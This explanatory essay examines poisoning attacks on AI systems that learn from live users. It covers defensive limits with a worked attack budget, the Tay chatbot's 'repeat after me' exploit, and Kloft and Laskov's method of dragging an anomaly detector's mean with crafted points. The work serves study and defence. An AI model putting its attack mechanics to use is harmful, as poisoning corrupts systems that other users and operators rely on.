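# Limits on learning from live users as a defence against adversarial users

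## How a system learns from its users, and where limits can be placed

Online learning means changing an AI system after its release, using data that arrives while people use it. The system may change after every message or in frequent batches. Developers do this because ordinary use reveals things that tests miss, such as which suggestions people keep and which they delete. But users can also poison the system, which means supplying data or feedback chosen to make it learn what an attacker wants. They can do this from an ordinary account, without breaking in. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after 16 hours in 2016.

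The developers of most AI systems train a model, test it, release it and leave it unchanged until the next version. A hostile user can trick such a model within a conversation, but the model stays the same for other users. With online learning, one person's behaviour can change what other people get. Operators can limit this effect at several points between a user's action and the next release.

### From one keystroke to a new version

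Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has described its learning loop in some detail. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key or ignores by typing on. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. RL is reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a higher numerical reward. The loop begins with collection, when the editor records whether the programmer accepted the suggestion.

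Software then converts that record into a training signal. In Jain's simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. Showing the suggestion therefore has a higher average reward than showing nothing only when *p* is above 0.25.

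The update uses a standard result about how reward changes as a model changes:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s, \theta)\, R(s,a)\big]$$

The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *J* is the average reward, *s* is the code on the screen, *a* is the suggestion, π is the probability that the model makes that suggestion, and *R* is the reward it earned. The logarithm term gives the direction to move the weights to make the suggestion more likely. *R* sets how far to move them, and a negative *R* reverses the direction. The average covers all the feedback in the batch, so each acceptance or rejection contributes a small change to the weights.

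A staged acceptance counts the same as a sincere one in this formula. Suppose honest programmers accept a certain bad suggestion one time in ten, so training teaches the model to withhold it. If attackers supply a share *q* of the feedback on that suggestion and always accept, the acceptance rate becomes *q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), which passes 0.25 once *q* exceeds one sixth. Almost no one could supply one sixth of 400 million requests, but one sixth of the feedback on a suggestion that appears only in some obscure kind of file might be a few dozen keystrokes. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, so the figure is only an illustration, but rare situations are easy to poison for the same reason in any system that learns from votes.

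The last steps are testing and release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor runs a set of evaluations on each updated version of Composer, its larger coding model, and deploys it if they show no significant regressions. The next round of users then judges the new version's output, and the loop starts again.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes a method for learning from users without ratings. Models often revise an answer sensibly once they have the user's follow-up message, and the method uses that revision as the training signal. Anything a user types after an answer can therefore influence training.

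### Weights, adapters and notes

Where a lesson is stored determines who it affects and how easily an operator can remove it. A change to the main weights affects everyone who uses that version of the model. It also mixes with everything else in the weights, so to remove one bad lesson, an operator usually has to restore an earlier copy of the whole model.

An adapter is a small set of added parameters that developers train while the main model stays fixed. The most common type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, compares it to a sticky note on a page of a cookbook and says one adapter needs about as much memory as a short phone video. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) used an adapter for a small shopping assistant that worked through 30 simulated tasks a day. Each night the software trained the adapter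 on the day's accepted attempts, and each morning it loaded the result on top of an unchanged base model. An operator can restore the original model by removing the adapter. It can also give each customer a separate adapter, so that what the system learns from one customer doesn't affect another's adapter.

Saved notes don't change a model's parameters. When Claude seems to remember a user, it is consulting a separate store of text from earlier chats, according to Transformer. Notes usually serve one person, though some products share them. PromptQL's *AI Tool That Learns From Team Corrections and Gets Smarter Over Time* (2026) describes how users of the company's workplace assistant can correct an answer, edit the proposed entry and add it to a wiki that the whole team and the assistant use. A planted note in such a wiki would mislead everyone on the team, but a person can read and delete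 it, which nobody can do with a number in a weight matrix.

### Which assistants learn from their users in 2026

Transformer reports that frontier models' weights stay fixed after deployment, and that praising a model in a chat has no effect on them. The article considers this a good thing for now: if every piece of feedback triggered an update, bad actors could easily make a model racist, and even well-meaning users would in time erode its original training. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, IBM architect Gabe Goodhart argues that static weights are a basis for trust: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today."

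User feedback does reach these models, but later and in bulk. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT as one reward signal among several in an April 2025 update, and counts five major updates to the GPT‑4o model in roughly its first year. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* says that laboratories use 30 to 50 per cent of their computing power to serve users but let almost none of that experience improve the model. This criticism is slightly too strong, given OpenAI's use of votes, but it is fair about speed, since months can pass between a vote and any change it helps to cause.

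Coding tools are updated much faster. Jain reports that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and gather the data for the next training step, and Jackson and colleagues report releasing a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. Programming suits this pace because feedback comes quickly, typically within an hour of a suggested edit for Composer.

Other trades are following at a slower pace. Trajectory, a start-up founded by former Google and Apple researchers, adapts openly available models to each client company and retrains them periodically on failures seen in use, according to Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026). MediaPost reports that it currently updates them weekly and aims to do so every hour, or even at every interaction. Its clients include Harvey and Rogo, which make assistants for lawyers and financial analysts.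 UA.News' *Trajectory привлек $45 млн в раунде Series A* reports that Trajectory is opening its training platform to the public. For Decagon, which builds customer-service agents, the training data come from conversations that the AI could not resolve and passed to human staff. A customer who knows how to force that hand-over can therefore have some influence on which cases enter the training set. Because each client has its own model, a poisoned version would probably harm only that client's customers, which is an advantage over a single model for everybody.

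### The limits, in the order in which feedback meets them

At collection, an operator can impose a *learning rate limit*, which restricts how many contributions one user may make to learning in a given time, or how often the operator applies updates. This is different from the "learning rate" in machine learning, which is the step size, the factor that scales each adjustment to the weights (Kongsilp's was 0.0001). The step size does not limit how much any user contributes. An attacker may use many *fake accounts* to get round a per-user limit, a tactic computer scientists call a Sybil attack.

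*Intake screening* checks messages or feedback before the system learns from them. Kongsilp's screen was a second small model that read the user's request and reaction and returned "yes", "no" or "unclear". The assistant learned from an attempt only if the answer was "yes". The screening model stayed fixed during a run, so the assistant's own training could not make it more lenient. One version misclassified 2.9 per cent of negative reactions as approval, and when Kongsilp left booking and ordering tasks out of the screen's training, the error on those tasks was 8.1 per cent. These errors occurred on ordinary reactions, whereas an attacker who can probe a screen will look for inputs that it wrongly accepts.

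Two limits apply to the update itself. A *magnitude cap* limits how far one contribution, or one update, can move the system; if a contribution would exceed the cap, the software scales it down to fit. A *total drift cap* limits how far all updates together can move the system from a trusted reference version. With only a magnitude cap, many permitted updates in the same direction could still add up to a large change.

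The *evaluation gate* is a set of tests that an updated version must pass before it is released to replace the current one. If the tests compare each version only with its predecessor, a long series of models can pass, each slightly worse than the last.

*Scope* describes whether a learned change affects one conversation, one user or everybody. A narrow scope doesn't prevent poisoning, but it can confine the effects to the attacker. *Rollback* restores an earlier saved version, but only after somebody has noticed the problem. OpenAI took about 24 hours to fully roll back its April 2025 update. Even after a rollback, the poisoned feedback may remain in the training store and be used in the next update unless the operator removes it.

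### Why a limit on messages is not a limit on learning

Many services limit how many messages a user may send per minute. This controls server load and cost and slows some kinds of abuse, but it doesn't determine how much the system learns from each user. A model with fixed weights stays the same after thousands of messages. If a system does learn from users and has no cap on the size of each update, a single message might change it greatly.

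A limit on message rate hardly affects a patient attacker, since one message a minute looks harmless but adds up to 1,440 a day. Much of the feedback that systems learn from also doesn't come from messages. Cursor learns from accepted suggestions, and its measures of success for Composer include whether an edit survives in the user's code. A single message can also affect training repeatedly. Kongsilp's nightly training went over its examples twice and replayed the 150 most recent ones every night, so one bad example could affect the adapter for several nights in a row while the user sent nothing.

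If a system updates on every message, a message limit caps the number of contributions per account. That cap is one factor of the bound an operator needs, but a message limit does not restrict the other factors.

### A worked budget

Suppose one contribution can move the system at most a distance *C*, an account can make at most *m* contributions a day, and an attacker runs *k* accounts. After *T* days the attacker has made at most *k* × *m* × *T* contributions. The distance they cover together cannot exceed the sum of their separate lengths, so

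shift ≤ *k* × *m* × *C* × *T*.

If *C* = 0.001, *m* = 10 and *k* = 50, the attacker can move the system 0.5 units a day and reach a total drift cap of 2 units in four days. An evaluation has to come sooner than that to catch the drift before it can reach the cap.

The bound is reached only when every contribution points in the same direction, which a coordinated attacker can nearly achieve. Honest users' contributions are mostly less aligned. If 500 honest contributions of 0.001 units each pointed in unrelated directions, they would typically move the system about 0.001 × √500, or 0.022 units, while the attacker's 500 would move it 0.5. Honest users do agree on some things, or the system would have nothing to learn from them, but a small organised group can still do harm even when each person's influence is tightly capped.

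Loosening one factor at a time shows how much each one carries:

| Setting | Largest shift per day | Time to reach 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| *C* = 0.001, *m* = 10, *k* = 50 | 0.5 units | 4 days |
| *C* raised to 0.1 | 50 units | 58 minutes |
| *m* raised to 1,440 (one a minute) | 72 units | 40 minutes |
| *k* raised to 5,000 | 50 units | 58 minutes |

These times assume that the system updates continuously and that the attacker spreads contributions evenly over the day. With a nightly update, the whole day's shift would take effect at once.

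If *C* is unbounded, one contribution is enough, so counting accounts doesn't help. If *m* is unbounded, a single account can have as much influence as fifty. If *k* is unbounded, the attacker can obey the per-account limits and register more accounts, so the budget is only as effective as the operator's means of making accounts hard to obtain. Operators most easily forget to account for time. Without a drift cap, the original modest attacker moves the system more than 180 units in a year while obeying every other rule.

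The budget also shows why a gate needs to compare updates against a fixed baseline. With an update every five hours, 0.5 units a day is about 0.1 per update, so the attacker needs about nineteen updates to reach the cap, and each may not look alarming when compared only with the one before it.

The weakness of limiting how far a model's parameters can move is that distance in parameters is a poor measure of change in behaviour. Suppose a very simple model refuses a request *x* whenever the score *w* · *x* is above zero, where *w* is its list of weights. A shift Δ*w* changes the score by Δ*w* · *x*. If the shift is at right angles to *x*, the model still refuses, however large the shift is. But if the score was barely above zero, a tiny shift in the wrong direction makes the model comply. A large language model has billions of weights and far more complicated boundaries, and an attacker who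 chooses the feedback can partly choose the direction of the shift.

Kongsilp's experiments suggest, indirectly, that limiting a system to small nightly changes is weak reassurance. The training changed only a small adapter on the top eight layers and ran for at most 40 steps a night, yet three of five runs collapsed after the first night's lessons when the screen counted polite thanks as success. The experiments did not test the budget directly, because they capped the number of steps rather than the distance, and the simulated users were polite rather than hostile.

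Some methods of measuring distance count changes to some weights more than others. Elastic weight consolidation, which IBM lists among the standard techniques for learning without forgetting, penalises changes most heavily in the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. This helps protect the abilities those tasks measured but gives no special protection to safety behaviours outside them, so an operator still needs to test what the model does.

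### What limits cost

Every factor in the budget also applies to honest users. An expert who corrects forty mistakes a day under a limit of ten has thirty corrections ignored. Learning from honest users also uses up the cap on total drift, and once the system reaches that cap, the operator must stop the learning or approve a new reference version. An attacker could use up the cap on purpose to stop the system from learning.

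A model has to be stable enough to keep what it knows and plastic enough to take in something new. Researchers on continual learning, the wider field that studies models trained on a changing stream of data, call this tension the stability-plasticity dilemma. Updating less often also slows learning. The formula for Tab's updates holds only for suggestions made by the current version of the model, so after each step Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh feedback before taking another. Halving the number of releases roughly halves the number of steps. Narrowing the scope leaves less data to learn from, and Jackson and colleagues say their signal is so noisy that they need large batches before progress shows. Collecting that much feedback from one programmer might take a long time.

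Kongsilp measured most directly how much strict screening can hurt performance. A third version of the screen discarded any reaction in which the user had not given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs performed similarly to runs that learned from the true outcome of each purchase. Their performance then declined because too few lessons passed the screen, although those lessons were still clean. By day 60, the assistant was doing no better than one that had judged its own work.

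## Microsoft's Tay: a chatbot withdrawn after 16 hours

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter, Kik and GroupMe on 23 March 2016. Tay imitated the slang of a teenage girl, and Microsoft aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24. According to Tay's official website, quoted in Snopes (2016), Microsoft built it from public data and from material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. The company already ran a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, which had about 40 million users. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft's apology two days after the launch, research head Peter Lee wrote that the company had wondered whether such a bot would be as captivating in a very different culture.

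The website said that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, "so the experience can be more personalized for you". Walker (2016) reported in the magazine *Reason* that one of Tay's developers told BuzzFeed much the same on launch day. These remarks suggest that each user would mainly shape their own conversations. But Lee also wrote that Microsoft chose Twitter to reach a massive group of users and expected the AI to improve through more interaction. CNNMoney described Tay as essentially one central program that picked up new language as people talked to it. Microsoft never published the design, so outsiders don't know what Tay stored, how soon what it learned affected its replies, or whether what it learned from one user affected its replies to others.

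### 23 and 24 March 2016

The most detailed timeline comes from Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, who searched through tweets and message-board posts for his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). He gives clock times without a time zone.

Tay went online on Wednesday morning, 23 March. At 11:00 somebody started the first thread about it on /pol/, a section of the message board 4chan that requires no registration and whose regulars enjoy provoking people. Users there baited Tay more or less at random for almost six hours. Some of the answers amused them, but Thomas found no sign that the baiting had poisoned Tay. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat any text sent with the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later another user posted instructions on 4chan, with an example.

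That day Tay praised Hitler, abused feminists and blamed George W. Bush for the attacks of 11 September 2001. Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after launch, probably around midnight, since some reporters date the shutdown to Wednesday evening and others to Thursday. According to AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016), its last tweet was "C U soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today". Microsoft then deleted the offensive tweets, but people had already shared screenshots.

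The company's explanation changed over the next two days. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, quotes a statement from Thursday: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." On the same day, a spokesperson told AFP that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On Friday, Lee blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability, which he did not identify. The first statement points to learning as the cause, but the later two are at least as consistent with a fault in how Tay replied.

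Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in those 16 hours, or about 100 a minute. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) gives a slightly lower count, more than 95,000. If a reviewer needs 20 seconds to read a tweet and the message it answers, Microsoft would have needed more than 30 people reading without a break to approve every tweet before it was posted. Azeem Azhar, an AI expert whom Ingram quotes, thought that Microsoft should have moderated Tay by hand for the first few days and accepted slower replies. Five reviewers could have approved about 15 tweets a minute, so Tay would have posted far less.

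### Echoing text and learning it

At least two processes could have produced Tay's offensive tweets, and only one of them involves learning. Press reports and later accounts often attribute the tweets to a single process.

When a user wrote "repeat after me" and a sentence, Tay posted the sentence. Tay could do this without any change to the system that would affect other users. The evidence for echoing is strong, because the commands and replies appeared in public threads and several reporters described them. Thomas also noticed that news sites seemed to have taken their pictures from trolls' posts. Readers of those posts could not check what had come before Tay's reply, so an echoed sentence could look spontaneous.

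The origin of the function is less certain. Thomas argued that it was left over from ALICE, an older open-source chatbot that answers from hand-written rules, or from a similar library. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* adopts this explanation and calls Tay "backdoored, not turned". But Thomas inferred this from Tay's behaviour, without access to its code.

Learning would mean that Tay kept users' words and reused them later with other people. In the usual example, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that he "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum takes this as a sign that Tay had internalised what the trolls taught it. A Zeus News report adds that Tay called feminism a "cancer" and also wrote "i love feminism now", within 15 hours. It gave both admiring and insulting answers about Caitlyn Jenner, and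 nobody had asked it to repeat either. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* likewise describes Tay as parroting users at first and later generating its own offensive posts.

These replies show that echoing wasn't the only source of trouble, but they don't establish that Tay had learned from its users. Microsoft had trained it on public data before release, and a program that assembles sentences from such data can produce nonsense about Hitler without trolls. Thomas reads the Gervais reply this way, pointing out that the same sentence pattern, with Jesus and Christianity in place of Hitler and atheism, would have passed as a reasonable answer to a different question. The contradictory tweets about feminism seem to draw on many people's sentences, but those people could have written them before or after the launch.

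Better evidence that Tay learned from users would be a distinctive phrase that a user first sent to it on 23 March and that it later used with somebody who hadn't mentioned it. Thomas at first wrote that the trolls' text had entered Tay's language system and could be reused. He then searched for examples, found none and withdrew the claim in an update to his post. An operator with full logs could determine whether this happened. Thomas quotes the developer of another chatbot, which turned racist within a day or two. That developer looked through the logs and traced the change to one vitriolic user. Lee's apology reports no comparable finding about Tay.

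Later reference works give more confident accounts. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, combines the two processes into one sequence. According to *ATLAS*, users exploited Tay's training on its conversations by using "repeat after me" to skew its dataset towards racist language, which Tay then repeated unprompted to innocent users. This could be right if Tay stored what it echoed. However, MITRE's listed references are Microsoft's apology, the IEEE Spectrum article and two incident databases, and Microsoft doesn't claim in the apology that echoed text entered Tay's training data. O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad*, a chapter of a book on language-model security, also describes Tay as internalising offensive language, in wording close to IEEE Spectrum's. The Israeli institute INSS still lists Tay first among the real-world cases in its 2026 memorandum on data poisoning.

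Microsoft designed Tay to learn from conversations, so it probably learned something that day. But Tay is weaker evidence about poisoning than its reputation suggests, because many of the worst tweets echoed what users wrote, and none of these accounts of the incident traces a particular tweet to something Tay learned from a particular user.

### Which limits Tay had

No limit on learning could have stopped Tay from echoing users' words. Such limits matter for whatever Tay did learn, and measures similar to some of them would also have worked against the echoing.

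It is not known whether Tay had a cap on the size of each update (a magnitude cap) or on its total drift. If Tay adjusted statistics over many words, a magnitude cap would have kept the effect of each message small. If it stored whole sentences for reuse, a single message might have planted a slur, and limiting how far the model could move would have given little protection. Microsoft could instead have required several unconnected users to write something similar before Tay reused it, but the volunteers from 4chan could easily have met that condition.

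No account of Tay mentions a limit on how much each user could contribute to its learning. Such a limit would have helped less than it would against a lone attacker, because many real people took part in the attack. Suppose 1,000 trolls had each been allowed ten messages. If Tay received one message for every tweet it posted, their 10,000 messages would have been about a tenth of everything it received, and quite possibly most of what it received about Hitler.

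Tay seems to have had a limit on how often people could message it. When Microsoft accidentally put it back online during a test on 30 March, the account got stuck posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. If this was the standard reply to people who wrote too often, the limit applied to how often they could send messages, not to what Tay learned from them.

Microsoft had described Tay's public data as "modeled, cleaned and filtered", but CNNMoney observed that the same filtering didn't seem to apply to new things Tay learned. Reports differ on how much filtering there was after launch. Ingram thought Microsoft had no automatic filter for specific terms such as racist labels. In BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, company sources said Tay had some filters for vulgarity but no safeguards against hostile users. Tay also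 had a special rule for Gamergate, a controversy over sexism in video games that had led to much online abuse.

Azhar told Business Insider that a blacklist of terms would not have been hard to create. If Microsoft had checked every outgoing tweet against one, it could have stopped the crudest slurs, whether Tay had learned them or was merely repeating them. This would have been an output filter, not intake screening. It would still have let through "Hitler was right", which contains no vulgar word, unless the list banned Hitler's name. For Tay, a filter on everything it posted probably had the best chance of changing the outcome, because it would have covered both learned and repeated material. Meta later tried filtering by user instead of by message in its chatbot BlenderBot 3.

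It is unclear whether what Tay learned from one user affected its replies to others. CNNMoney's description of a single central program suggests that it could, while the promise of personalisation suggests some separation between users. If Microsoft had confined each user's phrases to that user's own conversations, trolls could not have taught Tay to insult strangers. They could still have made it repeat their phrases back to them, and anyone could have seen those replies on Twitter under Tay's name. Private replies would have kept them out of public view unless the trolls published screenshots.

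Microsoft tested Tay before launch, but no source mentions an evaluation gate for what it learned afterwards. A gate would have required a delay before users' messages affected the bot. If Microsoft had held new material for 24 hours and tested the updated bot before releasing it, Tay, which was withdrawn after 16 hours, would have gone offline before anything it learned from users took effect. Any offensive tweets would then have come from echoing or from the original training data. However, the delay would also have kept Tay from learning anything during the day, when Microsoft was advertising a bot that improved as people talked to it.

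Microsoft switched Tay off, but it is unknown whether the company had a clean earlier version to restore. Restoring one would have removed anything Tay had learned from the trolls, but not the echo function if that was already in the launch version, as it probably was. The instructions for using it were still on 4chan, so Microsoft needed to repair the bot. Lee wrote that the company was working on the specific vulnerability.

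### Why preparing for many kinds of abuse was not enough

Lee wrote that Microsoft had "prepared for many types of abuses of the system" but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He mentioned a lot of filtering, extensive user studies with diverse groups, and stress tests. The rule on Gamergate is a visible example of this preparation. But such filters cover particular words and topics, so even a long list of forbidden subjects would have given little protection against users who could dictate a whole reply with "repeat after me".

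Microsoft's tests probably had a similar gap. The company stress-tested Tay "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience", and people who join a user study mostly try to have a normal conversation, while the 4chan users were trying to make Tay fail. At its average rate, Tay would have posted about 35,000 tweets between the first thread and the discovery of the command, and each tweet gave somebody a chance to find a weakness. Only one person had to succeed, because everyone else could copy the method within minutes.

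Thomas took Microsoft's apology to mean that the company had not tested enough for trolling. He argued that the more likely cause was poor quality control, which had failed to find and remove the leftover command. If he was right, a developer with a complete list of Tay's rules could have found the problem without simulating an attack. Microsoft has not confirmed his theory, but a review of what any user could make the bot do would have been useful either way.

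Both processes had also failed in public before. Ingram recalls a Coca-Cola bot from the previous year that retweeted messages from fans, until the website Gawker got it to retweet passages from *Mein Kampf*. NDTV describes *Bot or Not?*, a 2014 game by Anthony Garvan in which players guessed whether they were talking to a person or a bot. The bot learned from its earlier conversations and began to go wrong after the game became popular on Reddit. Microsoft may have given more weight to XiaoIce's good record in China than to these smaller failures.

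Microsoft released a successor, Zo, later in 2016 and kept it active on social networks until 2019. According to IEEE Spectrum, Zo shut down conversations about contentious subjects such as politics and religion. If a user kept pressing, Zo left the conversation with a line such as "im better than u bye". This restricted what Zo would discuss rather than what it could learn, and it applied to harmless questions as well as hostile ones.

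## An anomaly detector with proven limits on what an attacker can shift

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) proved how far, under several limits, an attacker can shift a program that flags unusual requests to a web server, and they tested the results on real traffic. The program is much simpler than Tay, and nobody outside Microsoft can calculate how far hostile users moved Tay.

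The program is an anomaly detector. It learns what normal requests look like and flags the rest, so it can catch attacks nobody has seen before. Normal traffic changes over time, so the detector has to keep learning. Nobody checks the requests it learns from, and anyone on the internet can send one.

### How an attacker drags the mean

Software first turns each request into a point in a mathematical space. In Kloft and Laskov's tests, the coordinates recorded which three-byte sequences the request contained. The detector keeps the mean of past points. If a new point lies within a fixed radius *r* of that mean, the detector accepts it and updates the mean with it. Otherwise, it flags the point and leaves the mean unchanged. The operator sets *r* by hand because attackers could also poison a radius that the detector adjusted itself.

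Suppose an attacker wants to send a harmful request that lies six radii from the mean. The detector would flag it, so the attacker first sends requests that the detector will accept. The attacker does best to place each one on the straight line from the current mean to the harmful request, at distance *r* from the mean. The detector would reject a point further out, and a point off the line would move the mean partly sideways. Each accepted point moves the mean a little, and the accepted region moves with it, so the attacker can place the next point slightly further out. Once the mean has moved five radii, the harmful request lies on the edge of the region and the detector accepts it.

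Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the current mean. This is a normal precaution in security research, and it is realistic here because anyone who can watch the same traffic can estimate the mean.

The detector's radius already provides two of the limits described earlier. It works as intake screening, and it creates a magnitude cap because no accepted point lies more than one radius from the mean.

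### If the detector keeps all its data

Suppose the detector starts with *n* clean points and never discards anything. After the *k*-th attack point arrives, the mean covers *n* + *k* points. The new point lay one radius from the old mean, so it moves the mean by 1/(*n* + *k*) radii. After *i* attack points the total shift *D*, in radii, is

$$D = \frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+i} \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right).$$

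The inequality holds because each term is smaller than the area under the curve 1/*x* over the unit interval just before it. Kloft and Laskov's theorem gives the same bound. The index in their formula for a single step is one too low, but the sum they then use is correct.

Rearranging the bound shows that an attacker needs at least *n*(*e*^*D* − 1) points to achieve a shift of *D* radii. For *n* = 1,000 and a target of five radii, that is about 147,000 points. The first radius requires about 1,700 of them and the fifth almost 94,000, because each new point has less effect as the data accumulate.

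*Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) traces the first analysis of this detector to work by Blaine Nelson in 2005 and by Nelson and Anthony Joseph in 2006. Nelson and Joseph had found that the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the size of the shift, including when the operator limits the number of updates. Limiting updates can only hinder this attacker. If the detector updates once a night, every point it accepts that day lies within one radius of the same mean, so the mean cannot move a full radius overnight, however many points the attacker sends.

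### Forgetting old data

A detector that keeps all its past data also learns slowly from honest users. Suppose it has seen a million requests when normal traffic changes permanently, but slightly enough that the detector still accepts the new requests. It would need nine million more requests to move the mean 90 per cent of the way to its new value. Kloft and Laskov consider the exponential result of little practical use because keeping all the data defeats the purpose of online learning.

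The usual alternative is a window of fixed size *n*, which drops old data whenever a new point enters. In the simplest version, the new point takes over one *n*-th of the current mean's weight. With a window of 1,000, the mean then covers 90 per cent of a change in honest traffic in about 2,300 requests. But each attack point at the edge now moves the mean by 1/*n* radii, however many came before it. After *i* points the mean has shifted by *i*/*n* radii, as Kloft and Laskov's theorem also states, so a shift of five radii takes 5,000 points instead of 147,000.

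Other ways of forgetting don't protect the detector. If it discards a random point each time, the average shift is the same. Kloft and Laskov say that discarding the oldest point can be handled similarly, but this helps the attacker more than *i*/*n* suggests, because the oldest points lie behind the moving mean and removing them also pushes it forward. A step-by-step calculation for a window of 1,000 points gives a shift of about 1.7 radii after the first 1,000 attack points, and all five radii after about 2,700.

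Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the old point nearest to the new one, which might be expected to preserve variety in the window. In simulations with 100 starting points, the shift still grew at a steady rate. That rate was higher in spaces with more dimensions, where this rule eventually did slightly worse than the simplest one.

The suggested compromise is a large window. Doubling its size, *n*, doubles the number of points the attacker needs, but it also doubles the time the detector takes to follow a genuine change. An operator might try to forget old points quickly only when a genuine change is detected. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes how attackers can exploit that plan by making poisoned data look like a genuine change. They can also inject poisoned data during a genuine change, when even a small amount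 considerably slows the system's adaptation.

Long memory isn't always safer either. A detector that keeps everything takes smaller and smaller steps, and *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) reports that classifiers with rapidly shrinking steps were more vulnerable to attack. This is probably because poison that arrives early, while the steps are large, is hard for later honest data to undo. Kloft and Laskov's detector avoids this problem because it starts with *n* clean points.

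### Limiting the attacker's share

The calculations so far assume that the attacker sends every point, but on a working website most requests come from ordinary users. Suppose that each arriving point has a probability *v* of coming from the attacker, and that honest points still average out at the original mean. With a window of *n*, an attack point moves the mean forward by 1/*n* radii. An honest point lies, on average, *D* radii behind the current mean, so it moves the mean back by *D*/*n*. The expected change per arrival is

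$$\frac{v - (1-v)D}{n}.$$

At first *D* is near zero and the attacker makes progress. As *D* grows, honest points offset more of the attacker's effect, until they cancel it at *D* = *v*/(1 − *v*). The expected shift cannot exceed that value, however long the attack lasts.

When the attacker supplies 5 per cent of the data (*v* = 5 per cent), the ceiling is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053 radii. The mean covers nine-tenths of that distance within about 2,400 arrivals, about 120 of them the attacker's. After that, the attacker's points do little more than hold the mean in place. To move the mean five radii on average, the attacker would have to supply five-sixths of the data.

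Kloft and Laskov prove the same ceiling and give the whole curve:

$$E(D_i) = \left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1-v}{n}\right)^i\right)\frac{v}{1-v},$$

where *i* now counts all arrivals, honest ones included. One sentence in their discussion puts the condition backwards. The attack fails when the shift it needs is larger than the ceiling, not smaller.

The table shows how many points the attacker must send when *n* = 1,000.

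| Shift wanted | All data kept, attacker sends everything | Fixed window, attacker sends everything | Fixed window, attacker sends 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 radii | 52 | 50 | about 158, among 3,150 arrivals |
| 1 radius | about 1,700 | 1,000 | never |
| 5 radii | about 147,000 | 5,000 | never |

The limit applies to the expected shift, so a lucky run of attack points could move the mean somewhat further. Kloft and Laskov also bound the variance. For this window and share, their formula gives a long-run standard deviation of no more than about 0.024 radii, so luck will not move the mean the remaining five radii.

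In both fixed-window columns, the magnitude cap prevents any attack point from moving the mean by more than a thousandth of a radius. This cap slows the attacker but doesn't limit the total shift, because the detector measures each step from wherever the previous steps left the mean. The limit on the attacker's share does bound the total shift. In the general budget worked out earlier, the possible shift grows with every day of the attack because that budget includes the attacker's pushes but not the honest users' pull in the other direction.

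Limiting the attacker's share also eases the trade-off between forgetting and resisting, since the ceiling doesn't depend on *n*. A detector that kept all its data would approach the same ceiling, only more slowly. An operator who can keep the attacker's share low can therefore choose a short window and follow honest changes quickly. However, a shorter window makes the mean vary more. With a window of 100, the bound on the standard deviation rises to about 0.075 radii.

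### A further limit on false alarms

The ceiling rests on the assumption that the detector learns from every honest point. But the detector rejects any point outside the radius, and as the mean moves, honest points on the side it is moving away from begin to fall outside. Those points no longer pull the mean back, so the attacker's share of the points the detector learns from rises above *v*.

Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit on false alarms, which are honest requests that the detector flags. If the proportion of honest requests it flags exceeds a threshold α, the operator restores a safe earlier state. The ceiling on the expected shift then becomes

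$$\frac{v + \alpha(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-\alpha)}.$$

When α = 0, this equals the earlier ceiling. With *v* = 5 per cent and α = 0.5 per cent, the new ceiling is 0.058 radii instead of 0.053, so allowing for rejected honest points raises the ceiling only slightly as long as the threshold is low. The proof also requires honest data to be spread symmetrically along the direction of the attack.

This arrangement combines an evaluation gate with rollback. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new traffic for, say, 24 hours, estimating the false alarm rate, and only then letting the detector learn from it. Estimating that rate is difficult because the operator must know which flagged requests were honest. In their experiments, Kloft and Laskov could set aside 500 requests known to be clean. An operator who counted everything the detector flagged would include real attacks, and an attacker could send strange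 but harmless requests to exceed the threshold and stop the learning. Kloft and Laskov mention such junk data but do not analyse it.

### The test on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov recorded 145,069 web requests over ten days at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST and drew a sample of 2,950. For the harmful requests, they used Metasploit, a security testing toolkit, to generate 69 examples of 20 known exploits.

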